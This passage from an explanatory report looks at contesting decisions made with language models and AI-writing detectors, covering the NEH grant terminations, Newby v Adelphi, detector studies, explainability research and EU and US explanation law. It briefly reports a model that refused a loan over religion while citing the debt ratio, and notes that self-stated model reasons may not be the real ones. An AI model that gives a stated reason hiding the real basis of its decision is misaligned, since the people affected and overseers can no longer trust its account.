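The effect of these records is clear because the same judge ruled on the same claim before and after seeing them. In July 2025, McMahon temporarily blocked the terminations on free speech grounds, but found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE had acted without legal authority. After seeing the emails, the lists and the testimony, she ruled for the plaintiffs on that claim as well.

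Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of the evidence was permanently lost. ACLS and two other associations asked the court to punish the government for losing the messages. McMahon criticised the use of the app but refused, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the case. If the spreadsheets had been lost instead, it is hard to see how anyone could have shown what ChatGPT was asked or what it answered.

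### What the court held

On 7 May 2026, McMahon declared the terminations unlawful on three grounds:

- Congress had given DOGE no authority over NEH grants. McDonald's signature did not help, because it was only a "fig leaf" for a decision that DOGE had made.
- The terminations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because DOGE cancelled grants for views it associated with DEI and for their connection to the Biden administration.
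- They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to select grants.

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, which made the classifications the government's own. This part of the ruling probably has the widest relevance to text pipelines, since any public body that used a language model could otherwise blame the software for its decisions.

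None of the three grounds required the plaintiffs to explain how ChatGPT reached its answers, or even to show that the answers were wrong. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE had marked as DEI and terminated for that reason, and wrote that it didn't matter whether the label was correct. Claims over the grants for the Boston Pops tapes and for a documentary about Jewish women in slave labour during the Holocaust succeeded on the same basis.

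The ruling also leaves open whether a rationale like ChatGPT's would be good enough if a body with proper authority used one for a lawful purpose. The plaintiffs had originally also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn agency decisions that lack a reasoned explanation. McMahon did not decide that claim, partly because recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that the court could hear it.

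The court ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and permanently barred it from giving them any effect. It did not order immediate payment of the grants, which may require a separate case in another court. On 6 July 2026, the government appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* says the judges there are considering whether the terminations violated equal protection. The plaintiffs brought a second appeal over closed NEH offices and discontinued programmes, according to ACLS's *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding* (2026).

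### What a human signature adds

Organisations often present human sign-off as the safeguard that makes the rest of a pipeline acceptable. In principle, it could correct many of the pipeline's mistakes. If 23% of cases contain a mistake after five steps, and a manager catches four out of five mistakes, fewer than 5% of cases will still contain one.

However, a manager can only catch mistakes that are visible in the material they review. In the disability claim, the spreadsheet contains "No" and perhaps "can climb stairs". Both look reasonable, and the word "can't" exists only in the recording. McDonald could spot some of the bad rationales because they were obviously absurd, but he would have had much more trouble with a sensible-sounding rationale based on a misleading description.

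People also tend to go along with a model's advice. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI*, where 528 people screened job applicants with help from a simulated AI. Each participant read a job description and five CVs, then chose three candidates to interview. Names and memberships, such as in an Asian student union, indicated the candidates' race. With no advice, or with advice that favoured no race, participants chose White candidates and others at about the same rate. When the advice favoured one race, participants did too, and when it was most biased, they chose the favoured candidates about 90% of the time.

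The candidates who differed in race had equally good CVs, so participants could follow the AI without choosing someone worse. Using its advice to break a tie may have seemed sensible, and the experiment doesn't show how often people would follow advice to pick a clearly weaker candidate. The participants were online volunteers, not recruiters with their own reputations at stake. But bias is hardest to notice in a tie, because each choice looks defensible by itself. Some participants followed the biased advice even though they thought it was poor or didn't matter to them.

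A reviewer's signature is weak evidence that a decision was checked unless the organisation also records what the reviewer did. Suppose a manager approves 1,000 outputs in an eight-hour day, or about one every 29 seconds. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases and the manager catches half of the errors, the log should contain about 25 changes. If it contains none, either the model was far better than expected or the manager was approving cases without reading them. The organisation could find out which by adding a few cases with known mistakes.

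At the NEH, this kind of log would instead have shown that McDonald read at least some of the rationales, recognised that they were wrong, and objected in writing. DOGE cancelled the grants anyway and put his name on the letters.

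## What evidence overturns a decision, and do explanations supply it?

In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in a history essay after getting help from a tutor in the university's support programme. His professor gave it a zero and reported him for cheating, citing a score of 100% from Turnitin, a service that detects AI writing. Newby denied using AI and sent in results from two other detectors, which both put the chance of AI use at 0%. The university's academic integrity officer found him responsible, ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop, and later rejected his appeal.

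In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Judge Marber (2026) annulled the finding against Newby and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. The professor had emailed Newby the day after the finding, encouraging him to object, which in Marber's view undermined the accusation. The officer had ignored the other detectors' results, Newby had no adviser although the university's rules promised him one, and he had no real appeal because it went to the same person. Marber did not rule on Turnitin's accuracy, and nobody had to explain its score. Like the NEH grant holders, Newby won because of what people had done. The case cost his family a six-figure sum in legal fees, according to Newsday. Internal appeals can also succeed. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a Houston student successfully appealed an F for suspected AI use.

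### Three meanings of a correct decision

A faulty process doesn't prove that an accusation is false. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, ask what evidence should persuade an institution to reverse a decision by its own standards. They start from a hidden fact y, which here is 1 if the student used AI and 0 if not. The institution can't observe y, so it relies on information x, such as the essay. Three decisions can then come apart:

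- The **normatively correct** decision matches the hidden fact: d* = y.
- The **epistemically correct** decision is the one that the information justifies: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here p(x) is the true probability that y = 1 given x, and τ is the institution's chosen cut-off.
- The **actual** decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the information on file, and either can be wrong.

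"Normative" refers only to the institution's own aims. A student who thinks universities should allow AI has a different complaint.

Suppose students hand in 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 2,000. A detector flags 85% of the AI-written essays and 1% of the others, which gives 1,700 correct flags and 80 false ones. A flagged essay therefore has a 95.5% chance of being AI-written. If the university's cut-off for failing a student is 95%, failing every flagged student is epistemically correct but normatively wrong for the 80 whose essays were not written by AI. If AI wrote only 500 of the essays, the probability would be about 82%, which is below the cut-off, so the same flag would no longer justify a fail.

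Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels at which someone can challenge a decision, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is false about this person | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The true information doesn't justify the decision | Incorrect values, predictive multiplicity |
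| Somewhere contestability | The model decides some similar case wrongly | Counterfactuals, Anchors |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for some similar case | LIME |

### How accurate are AI-writing detectors?

The best-known evidence against AI-text detectors dates from 2023. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts how Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers of English. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and at least one detector flagged 89 of them. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the same essays, the average rate fell to 11.6%.

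Newer tests found few or no false positives. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. The detector GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from before ChatGPT, and its false-positive rate was no higher for international applicants. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), GPTZero and its competitor Pangram both classified 200 human-written texts correctly. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), neither detector made a mistake on 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Zero errors in 306 is still compatible with a false-positive rate of about 1%, and none of the three tests covered Turnitin.

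Researchers test detectors on old texts because nobody can be sure that a recent one was written without AI. Pangram flagged 14.9% of abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, but Karr and colleagues can't tell how many of those flags were errors. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of the theology ones. Theologians may use more AI, or the detector may wrongly flag their prose more often.

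It can be unclear whether a text counts as AI-written. Karr and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash polish the wording of the original abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. At a university that allows this kind of help, such flags could lead to false accusations. Fewer than 4% of the AI rewrites were flagged after treatment with a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text. A student who uses AI only to polish her own writing may therefore be more likely to be accused than one who submits AI rewrites disguised this way.

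### Why explanations show only an error nearby

Suppose a counterfactual explanation had shown Newby that his essay would have passed without the word "furthermore". He might reply that one word can't settle who wrote an essay. Many scholars expect explanations to help people in this way, by exposing behaviour that conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the common-sense rule may be correct, but argue that the conclusion drawn from it is still weak.

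If two nearly identical cases deserve the same decision but get different ones, the model has decided one of them wrongly, but it could be either. In a small example adapted from their appendix, each applicant has a single field x between 0 and 1. The true probability of repaying a loan is p(x) = x, and the lender approves anyone above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x for applicants below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the others.

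| Applicant | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| x = 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |

The first applicant can show that the model approved a loan for someone almost identical to her. She is right that the model made a mistake, but it should have rejected both applications.

LIME, which fits a small scorecard around one case, supports even less. On a German credit dataset, Freiesleben and colleagues found an applicant whom a model refused at a requested amount of 1,344 and accepted at 1,382. LIME gave the amount a positive weight, although asking for more money should hardly make someone a safer borrower. The model was a deliberately overgrown decision tree with 68% accuracy, slightly worse than approving everyone. A slope in the wrong direction shows that some nearby probability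 is wrong, but all the decisions can still be right. In the small example, the model's estimate falls from 0.98 to 0.62 as x rises from 0.51 to 0.69, while the true probability rises, yet everyone in that range correctly gets a loan.

Anchors are rules that nearly guarantee a decision for similar cases, such as "refuse long loans to people with this type of bank account". An applicant might know a sound but conflicting rule, such as "people with large savings deserve approval". If enough similar people satisfy both rules, the model must be wrong about some of them, though not necessarily about the applicant.

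Freiesleben and colleagues use examples with named fields, but their argument seems even stronger for text. An essay can be changed by one word in millions of ways, so if it is close to the cut-off, at least one of those changes will probably reverse the result. Finding such a change is therefore little evidence about the writer.

### Disagreement between equally good models

Freiesleben and colleagues therefore turn to evidence about the decision itself, beginning with predictive multiplicity. Suppose a developer trains ten detectors on the same data by the same procedure, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and all ten do equally well in tests. Seven flag an essay and three clear it. If the essay deserves a flag, three detectors are wrong about it, and if it doesn't, seven are. Either way, at least 30% are wrong:

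P(wrong) ≥ min(share that flag, share that clear)

This probability applies to a detector picked at random from the ten. If the essay deserves a flag, the detector the university used made no error. Multiplicity therefore seems a good reason to examine a case more closely, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest. How much it should count also depends on who should get the benefit of the doubt. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proposed reporting multiplicity as routinely as error rates, and considering the favourable decision for people on whom the models disagree.

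In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), Gomez, Machado and colleagues measured multiplicity, or disagreement between similarly accurate models, in text classification. They fine-tuned a classifier for toxic posts 40 times, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a public reference model. At least two of the 35 disagreed on 34.2% of the test texts. Two versions picked at random disagreed on only 8.3%, so on a typical contested text about 86% of the versions gave one answer and 14% gave the other. For a second classifier, the two disagreement rates were 23.9% and 6.9%. Some of the disagreements were over texts that every human annotator had labelled the same way.

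However, the test texts were unusually hard. The reference model was right only 58% to 68% of the time on three of the four datasets, so conflicts are probably rarer in everyday moderation. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) also found that equally good models can overlap heavily in their predictions, which makes the problem much milder than a worst-case analysis implies.

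For a prompted model, the wording of the prompt is another arbitrary choice. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found that changes such as reordering the answer options barely affected accuracy on a medical test but changed the answers to more than half of the questions. The models they list were right on under 30% of the questions, so many answers must have been guesses. The questions were also about facts rather than people, but the idea carries over to decisions about people. If an employer tested two hiring prompts, found them equally accurate and picked one by taste, an applicant whom the other prompt would have shortlisted can fairly point to multiplicity. She can't make the same argument from an untested prompt, because it may be less accurate.

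Models from different companies are a harder case because Freiesleben and colleagues count only models from the same selection process, while many researchers require only similar accuracy. Newby's two results of 0% fit neither definition without evidence that those detectors were as accurate as Turnitin. Good detectors can still disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero cleared 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated. Such a disagreement gives a student reason to ask for a review, but it doesn't prove that she wrote the essay.

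### Wrong facts in a text

The loan applicant who proved that one of her missed payments was the bank's mistake had the second kind of evidence, an incorrect value. She could argue for reversing the refusal while assuming that the lender's formula was right, and the lender could hardly deny that assumption while relying on the formula.

It is less obvious what counts as a value in a narrative. Copying errors, such as "can" for "can't" in a transcript or an essay filed under the wrong student's name, are the easiest to deal with. Comparing the copy with the original proves the error, and rerunning the system on the corrected text shows whether it affected the decision. An accurate copy can also contain a false statement, such as a case note that a mother missed a visit she attended. A visitor log can disprove the statement, but correcting it also changes the wording, and Priest's experiment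 showed that a change in wording alone sometimes changes the result. One solution is to write ten differently worded versions of the note with the false statement and ten with the true one. If the system decides against the mother in nine of the first ten and only one of the others, then whether she attended the visit almost certainly made the difference.

Some statements can't be corrected by replacing a wrong value with the right one. "Uncooperative" is a judgement, so the mother can only offer evidence against it. Other statements are ambiguous. Newby's professor reported that Newby admitted using Grammarly, while Newby says he denied using it to write the essay. Both accounts could be accurate, because Grammarly corrects spelling as well as generating text, but the professor's report could still mislead a reader.

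This kind of evidence will rarely help a student contest the detector's score, because the detector's input is the essay, and the essay on file is normally the one the student handed in.

### Evidence that the system never saw

A student can also add new evidence to the file, such as the drafts, handwritten notes or version history that Freiesleben and colleagues give as examples. Flagging an essay may be the best decision based on the finished text alone, but no longer the best once someone examines the drafts. Evidence e overrules a decision if adding it to the original input x changes the decision, that is, if d(x) ≠ d(x, e).

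They argue from the principle that people should base beliefs on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that, with ideal predictions, extra evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. The proof gives a false accusation and a missed cheat equal weight, which fits a cut-off of 50%. With a stricter cut-off, the result holds only if false accusations get more weight than missed cheats.

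Karr and colleagues likewise recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the student's own explanation of the work. A record of several hours of typing, deleting and rearranging is strong evidence that the student wrote the work, though a patient student could fake one by retyping a chatbot's text. A missing record is much weaker evidence, since some honest students write in programs that save only the final version. For Newby, an account from his tutor might have been more useful, because it could have answered the professor's view, reported by Newsday, that the essay was "too advanced" for a first-year student.

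The same approach applies when a text pipeline drops context. The man whose summary lost the words "most days" needs the exact text the model received to prove the omission, then a rerun or a human review to determine whether it mattered. If he also sends a letter about his condition, the model can process it but can't check whether it is true, so somebody has to verify the letter before relying on the new result.

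### A limited number of queries

Counterfactuals look more useful if the aim is only to get a review. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving a person information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. They separate the evidence needed to trigger a review from the evidence needed to overturn the decision, and require only enough to trigger a review. Evidence that a detector changes its verdict when one word is changed might well meet that lower standard.

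Huang and Grote also discuss discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. If an applicant would have got an interview had he been white, that counterfactual is direct evidence of discrimination, whether or not the model's prediction was accurate. But "You would have got the job with a PhD" may be equally true, and the employer has an incentive to disclose that counterfactual instead. Protected traits also have to be checked in combination, because being white or being a man might make no difference alone while being a white man does, and five traits give 31 combinations.

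Counterfactuals miss other failures too. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets often lack iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so the pattern doesn't fit him. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" helps only someone who already knows these facts. In another example, a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual might reveal the mistake, but showing the applicant her record would do so reliably.

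Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows the field. They would limit the number of queries, because unlimited answers could let outsiders copy the model or extract private data. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to test a limited set of alternative inputs.

With text, the logistics manager could write her queries in seconds, but interpreting the answers would be harder. If the hiring system were as consistent as GPT-4o-mini was in Priest's experiment (97.2%), and she made 20 changes that had no real effect, the probability that at least one answer would differ by chance is 1 − 0.972²⁰, or about 43%. She would have to use much of her allowance on repeats, so 20 queries might cover two suspicions, with five runs of each version. Her queries also can't reveal multiplicity because,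 as Gomez and colleagues point out, that requires comparing several models.

A student could test a detector by submitting typed copies of essays that she wrote by hand in supervised exams. If the detector flagged four out of ten, its error rate on her writing would be far above 1%, and the university would have good reason to distrust the original flag. Deleting words from her essay until the score dropped to zero would be less useful, because it would teach her how to evade the detector and prove nothing about the essay. Few students would think of testing exam essays, which is an argument for the case worker.

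### A stricter standard for machines than for people

Huang and Grote cite critics who object that explanation rights hold algorithms to a higher standard than traditional institutions. Human readers are no better at spotting AI writing. Isley and colleagues showed admissions officers a mix of human and AI essays. The officers' ratings would have ranked a random AI essay as more suspicious than a random human one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure is approximate because the study relied on GPTZero's labels to determine which essays were AI-written. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, and a real applicant would never learn of such a suspicion.

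Courts don't ask professors for counterfactuals either. The law firm Steptoe contrasts Newby's case with *Yang v. Neprash*, in which the University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student over alleged AI use in an exam. The professor relied on a change in writing style and on ideas the course had not covered, without using a detector. In October 2025, a federal court dismissed the student's claim because he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal.

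The objection is strong against demands for multiplicity reports and repeated queries. No university asks ten professors to judge the same essay to see how many would accuse the student, and Gomez and colleagues needed hundreds of hours of processor time for two fairly small classifiers. But repeating a question is easier with software than with people, and one detector's mistakes can recur at every university that uses it. Huang and Grote leave open how much of a burden is reasonable. The objection is much weaker against letting people correct the record and present new evidence, since Newby and Yang were entitled to have their evidence heard whether the suspicion came from software or from a professor.

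## What explanation does the law require, and can text systems give it?

European Union law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, mainly so that they can contest them. The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and a rejected applicant would need to rely on three of its articles.

Article 15 lets her ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it processes about her. If it made an automated decision, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the consequences for her. Under Article 16, she can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding her own statement. Article 22 gives her the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows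 such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. Even then, she can ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

The word "solely" seems to create a loophole, because an organisation can say that a person made the final decision. A credit agency in Germany tried a version of this argument.

### A score can be a decision

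A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, saying these were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The regional data protection authority rejected her complaint.

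On SCHUFA's view, nobody would have had to give OQ an explanation, because the lender had made the decision but generally wouldn't have the information, which SCHUFA held. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) by ruling that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies whether or not the person invokes it.

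The logistics manager's case looks similar. Recruiters opened only applications that scored above 3, so her 2.1 excluded her, and a court following this ruling would probably treat the score as the decision. The answer would be less clear if recruiters read every application and used the score as one factor. They might then claim that they decided for themselves, although Wilson and colleagues' experiment suggests that people often follow such advice. A court would need evidence of how the recruiters used the score.

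### A phone contract for €10 a month

The next case dealt with what the explanation has to contain. An Austrian phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

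An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not meaningful information. Vienna's city authorities then declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went to another court, which appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value that each factor had for her
- the ranges within which different data get the same value

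The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check its account.

The lender could meet the first four requirements in half a page with its scorecard, but it couldn't meet them with a language model, because the model has no factors with values or ranges to report.

The CJEU did not adopt the list in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism worked and the result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because CK could not be expected to understand them. The complexity of the system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The CJEU suggested that a counterfactual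 explanation, which would tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, could be sufficient.

Under the English text of the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but the addition fits the Court's wording about procedure and principles, so it seems reasonable to treat both parts, which data were used and how, as the standard.

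The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful, and CK's experience shows why this matters. The account she received described her as creditworthy, but the phone company had apparently received a different one. The CJEU said that if the Austrian court confirmed this, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it arrived at the profile that led to the refusal. CK could also use her right of access to obtain that profile, because data that a company generates about a person are also that person's personal data. By the same reasoning, the logistics manager could probably ask for any chain of thought that the hiring model wrote about her, although the judgment doesn't discuss such texts.

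Trade secrets don't justify a blanket refusal. A company protecting one must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. This procedure could work quite well for a prompted model, because a judge can read the prompt in a few minutes even if the vendor regards it as secret. A judge would gain little from seeing the model's weights, which nobody can read, but an expert could use them to rerun the case.

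### Newer rules for credit and high-risk AI

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive avoids the problem with "solely" because its Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and request a review. Member states must apply the directive from 20 November 2026, so there has been almost no time to see how lenders respond.

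Article 18(3) of the directive may cause more trouble for text models. It requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. A letter contains such information, but its politeness is not a financial circumstance. If a lender's model responds to tone, as the complaint-handling models in Priest's experiment did, a consumer could argue that the lender broke this rule, however well it explained the assessment.

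Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions based on the output of listed high-risk systems, including those for hiring and assessing credit. A person can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that consumers seeking an explanation of a credit score must therefore rely on the directive instead.

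The EU has postponed most of the rules for these systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for listed high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers AI used in employment and credit assessment.

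It is less clear whether Article 86 is also delayed. The article is in a different chapter from the main obligations for high-risk systems, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that dates the amendments don't specifically address stay the same. On that reading, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. An employer could reply that the right covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules defining them don't apply yet. Until a court decides, a rejected applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

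### An explanation for the logistics manager

Suppose the logistics manager's employer wants to meet the CJEU's standard in full, and has kept every record. It could truthfully write something like this (the results are invented):

> A language model scored your application at 2.1 out of 5. We open only applications that score above 3, so nobody read yours. The model received the text of your CV, our job advertisement and the attached instructions, but not your covering letter. We scored your unchanged CV ten more times and got between 2.0 and 2.3. When we removed the line about caring for your father, the scores rose to between 3.2 and 3.5. Replacing your first name with a man's made no clear difference.

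This is a far better explanation than CK received. The applicant learns which documents the model processed and how a change would have affected the result, and an expert could confirm every sentence from the records or by repeating the runs. The applicant also learns that she did not get the interview because of a period of family care, and she can use that in court.

The employer still can't answer all the questions she might ask:

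| Her question | What the employer can support with evidence | What no current method can supply |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model receive? | The exact text and prompt | Nothing is missing |
| Which parts affected my score? | Results for the changes it tested | A complete list |
| How much did each fact count? | The average effect of changing one passage | One exact contribution per fact |
| Did the model understand my CV correctly? | Its answers to questions about the CV | The value it used for each fact in the score |
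| Why did the gap count against me? | Results for rewritten versions of that line | Proof that a stated reason is the real one |

If an applicant asks which of her data the model used, the literal answer is "all of it", because the model processes every token in the CV. That answer is useless to her, and it leaves out anything the model inferred, such as her age from the year she graduated.

The letter also doesn't explain why removing the line raised her score. The model may have reacted to the time out of work, to the mention of care, or to something it associates with women. The employer could narrow down the reason by replacing the line with one about two years of military service or study, but it could never test every possibility.

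An easier option is to ask the model for its reasons and send her the answer. Given the hint experiments, the employer could not truthfully say that this answer contains the real reason for her rejection, only that the model produced it.

The CJEU has not yet applied its standard to a language model, but the longer letter would probably meet it. If the employer had also found that a logistics certificate would have raised her score to 3.1, a letter telling her only that might meet the standard too, though it would be much less helpful. The judgment doesn't specify who chooses which variations to report, so it doesn't rule out the selective disclosure that worries Huang and Grote.

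### Are technical explanations a legal fiction?

Górski argues that explanations of this kind usually fail consumers. They come from tools made for developers, and lawyers who were shown texts with highlighted passages did not know how to interpret them. A bank can hand over weights or highlights and claim to have complied with the law while the customer learns nothing she can act on, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

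Górski proposes requiring justification instead. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but isn't expected to describe what happened in their brain or mind during the hearing. A judge also can't justify a ruling just by citing an expert's testimony, and Górski thinks a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score.

Others doubt technical explanations for different reasons. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) compared explanation methods with the needs of several fields of European law, including data protection and product liability. Each field needed different properties, and current methods didn't fully provide them. The methods fell short mainly on correctness, which is close to faithfulness, and on estimating how confident one can be in an explanation. *An Uninterpretable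 Right* goes further and argues that explanation rights are reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning don't match.

On the contrary view, these critics expect too much, because the law requires an explanation of the procedure and the main factors, not a causal account of the network. The CJEU's judgment partly supports this view, as it quotes official guidelines under which a company need not give a complex explanation of its algorithms. According to Górski, the guidelines call for the categories of data, why they are relevant, how the company built the profile and how it used the profile in the decision. An Amsterdam appeal court held in 2023 that a company had to disclose only the general weights of its factors, not their effect in one person's case. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) also notes that legal explanations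 may go beyond purely causal accounts.

This view is convincing about the procedure, because an employer can describe its prompt, its cut-off and how its software processes a CV without any research into neural networks. It is less convincing about the main factors. In a scorecard, those are the fields with the largest weights, but a prompted model has no list of weighted fields. The closest substitute is the prompt, which records what the employer wanted the model to consider. If the prompt mentions experience and qualifications but career gaps also affect the model's output, a letter listing experience and qualifications does not describe the principles "actually applied". The CJEU's ruling also covers the result in the individual case, so general weights would probably no longer be enough, even for a scorecard.

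Górski's proposal has a similar weakness. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one of two loan applications that differed only in religion, and cited the debt ratio. A bank could have turned that reason into a good legal justification. Judges may also give reasons other than their real ones, as Górski acknowledges, but a higher court can overturn a judgment if the stated reasons don't support it. Justifications would be more valuable if banks were bound by them in the same way. An applicant could then win by showing that the debt figure was wrong. She would still need a paired test, or something like it, to discover that her religion had played a part.

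### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but lenders there have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before language models existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, the reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just say that the applicant missed the qualifying score or failed to meet its internal standards.

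Under the CFPB's commentary, the reasons a lender gives must be the actual reasons for its decision and, if it used a scoring system, must relate to factors the system scored. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" can be a complete reason. The American duty is weaker than the European one in this respect.

Even this modest duty is awkward for a lender whose model reads a letter, because the model doesn't score a list of factors. The lender could change one passage at a time, rerun the model and report the passages with the largest effects. For the applicant who fell behind three times, the notice might then list "missed payments". But if her spelling had a larger effect, the notice would have to list that too, and a lender that tested only the sentences about money would miss it.

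### The Workday case

American employers have no comparable general duty to explain rejections to applicants. Kistler and Bhaumik are trying to overcome this by asking a court to treat Eightfold's scores like credit reports. The applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* are instead suing for discrimination, which requires evidence of what the software does but not an explanation of any single score.

Derek Mobley, the first plaintiff, argues that Workday is liable as an "agent" of the employers that use its software, not as his prospective employer (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). The court let the case go ahead in July 2024, and in May 2025 it provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim. In January 2026, according to HR Dive, Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from practices that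 unintentionally disadvantage older people. The court issued a further order on 6 March. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing summed it up as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, a response to more excited accounts.

The latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, matters more for text systems. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss a claim that Workday's software can screen out people with disabilities through "proxy indicators", such as gaps in employment history. She also held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

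The ruling allows the plaintiffs to try to prove that Workday's software penalises CV gaps, but doesn't establish that it does. They could do so without knowing how the model works, by scoring the same CVs with and without a gap. Workday says the claims are false and that its technology assesses only job qualifications. The same test would help to check that statement, but only someone with access to the system as employers configured it could run the test.

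That access may be hard to arrange. In its November filings, Workday called itself a vendor "that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. Bot Mutiny reports that more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and that the proposed classes cover applications to hundreds of employers over six years. One disputed feature compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Customers configure these features themselves, so the plaintiffs may need records from the employers as well as from Workday.

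### A duty to explain without the evidence

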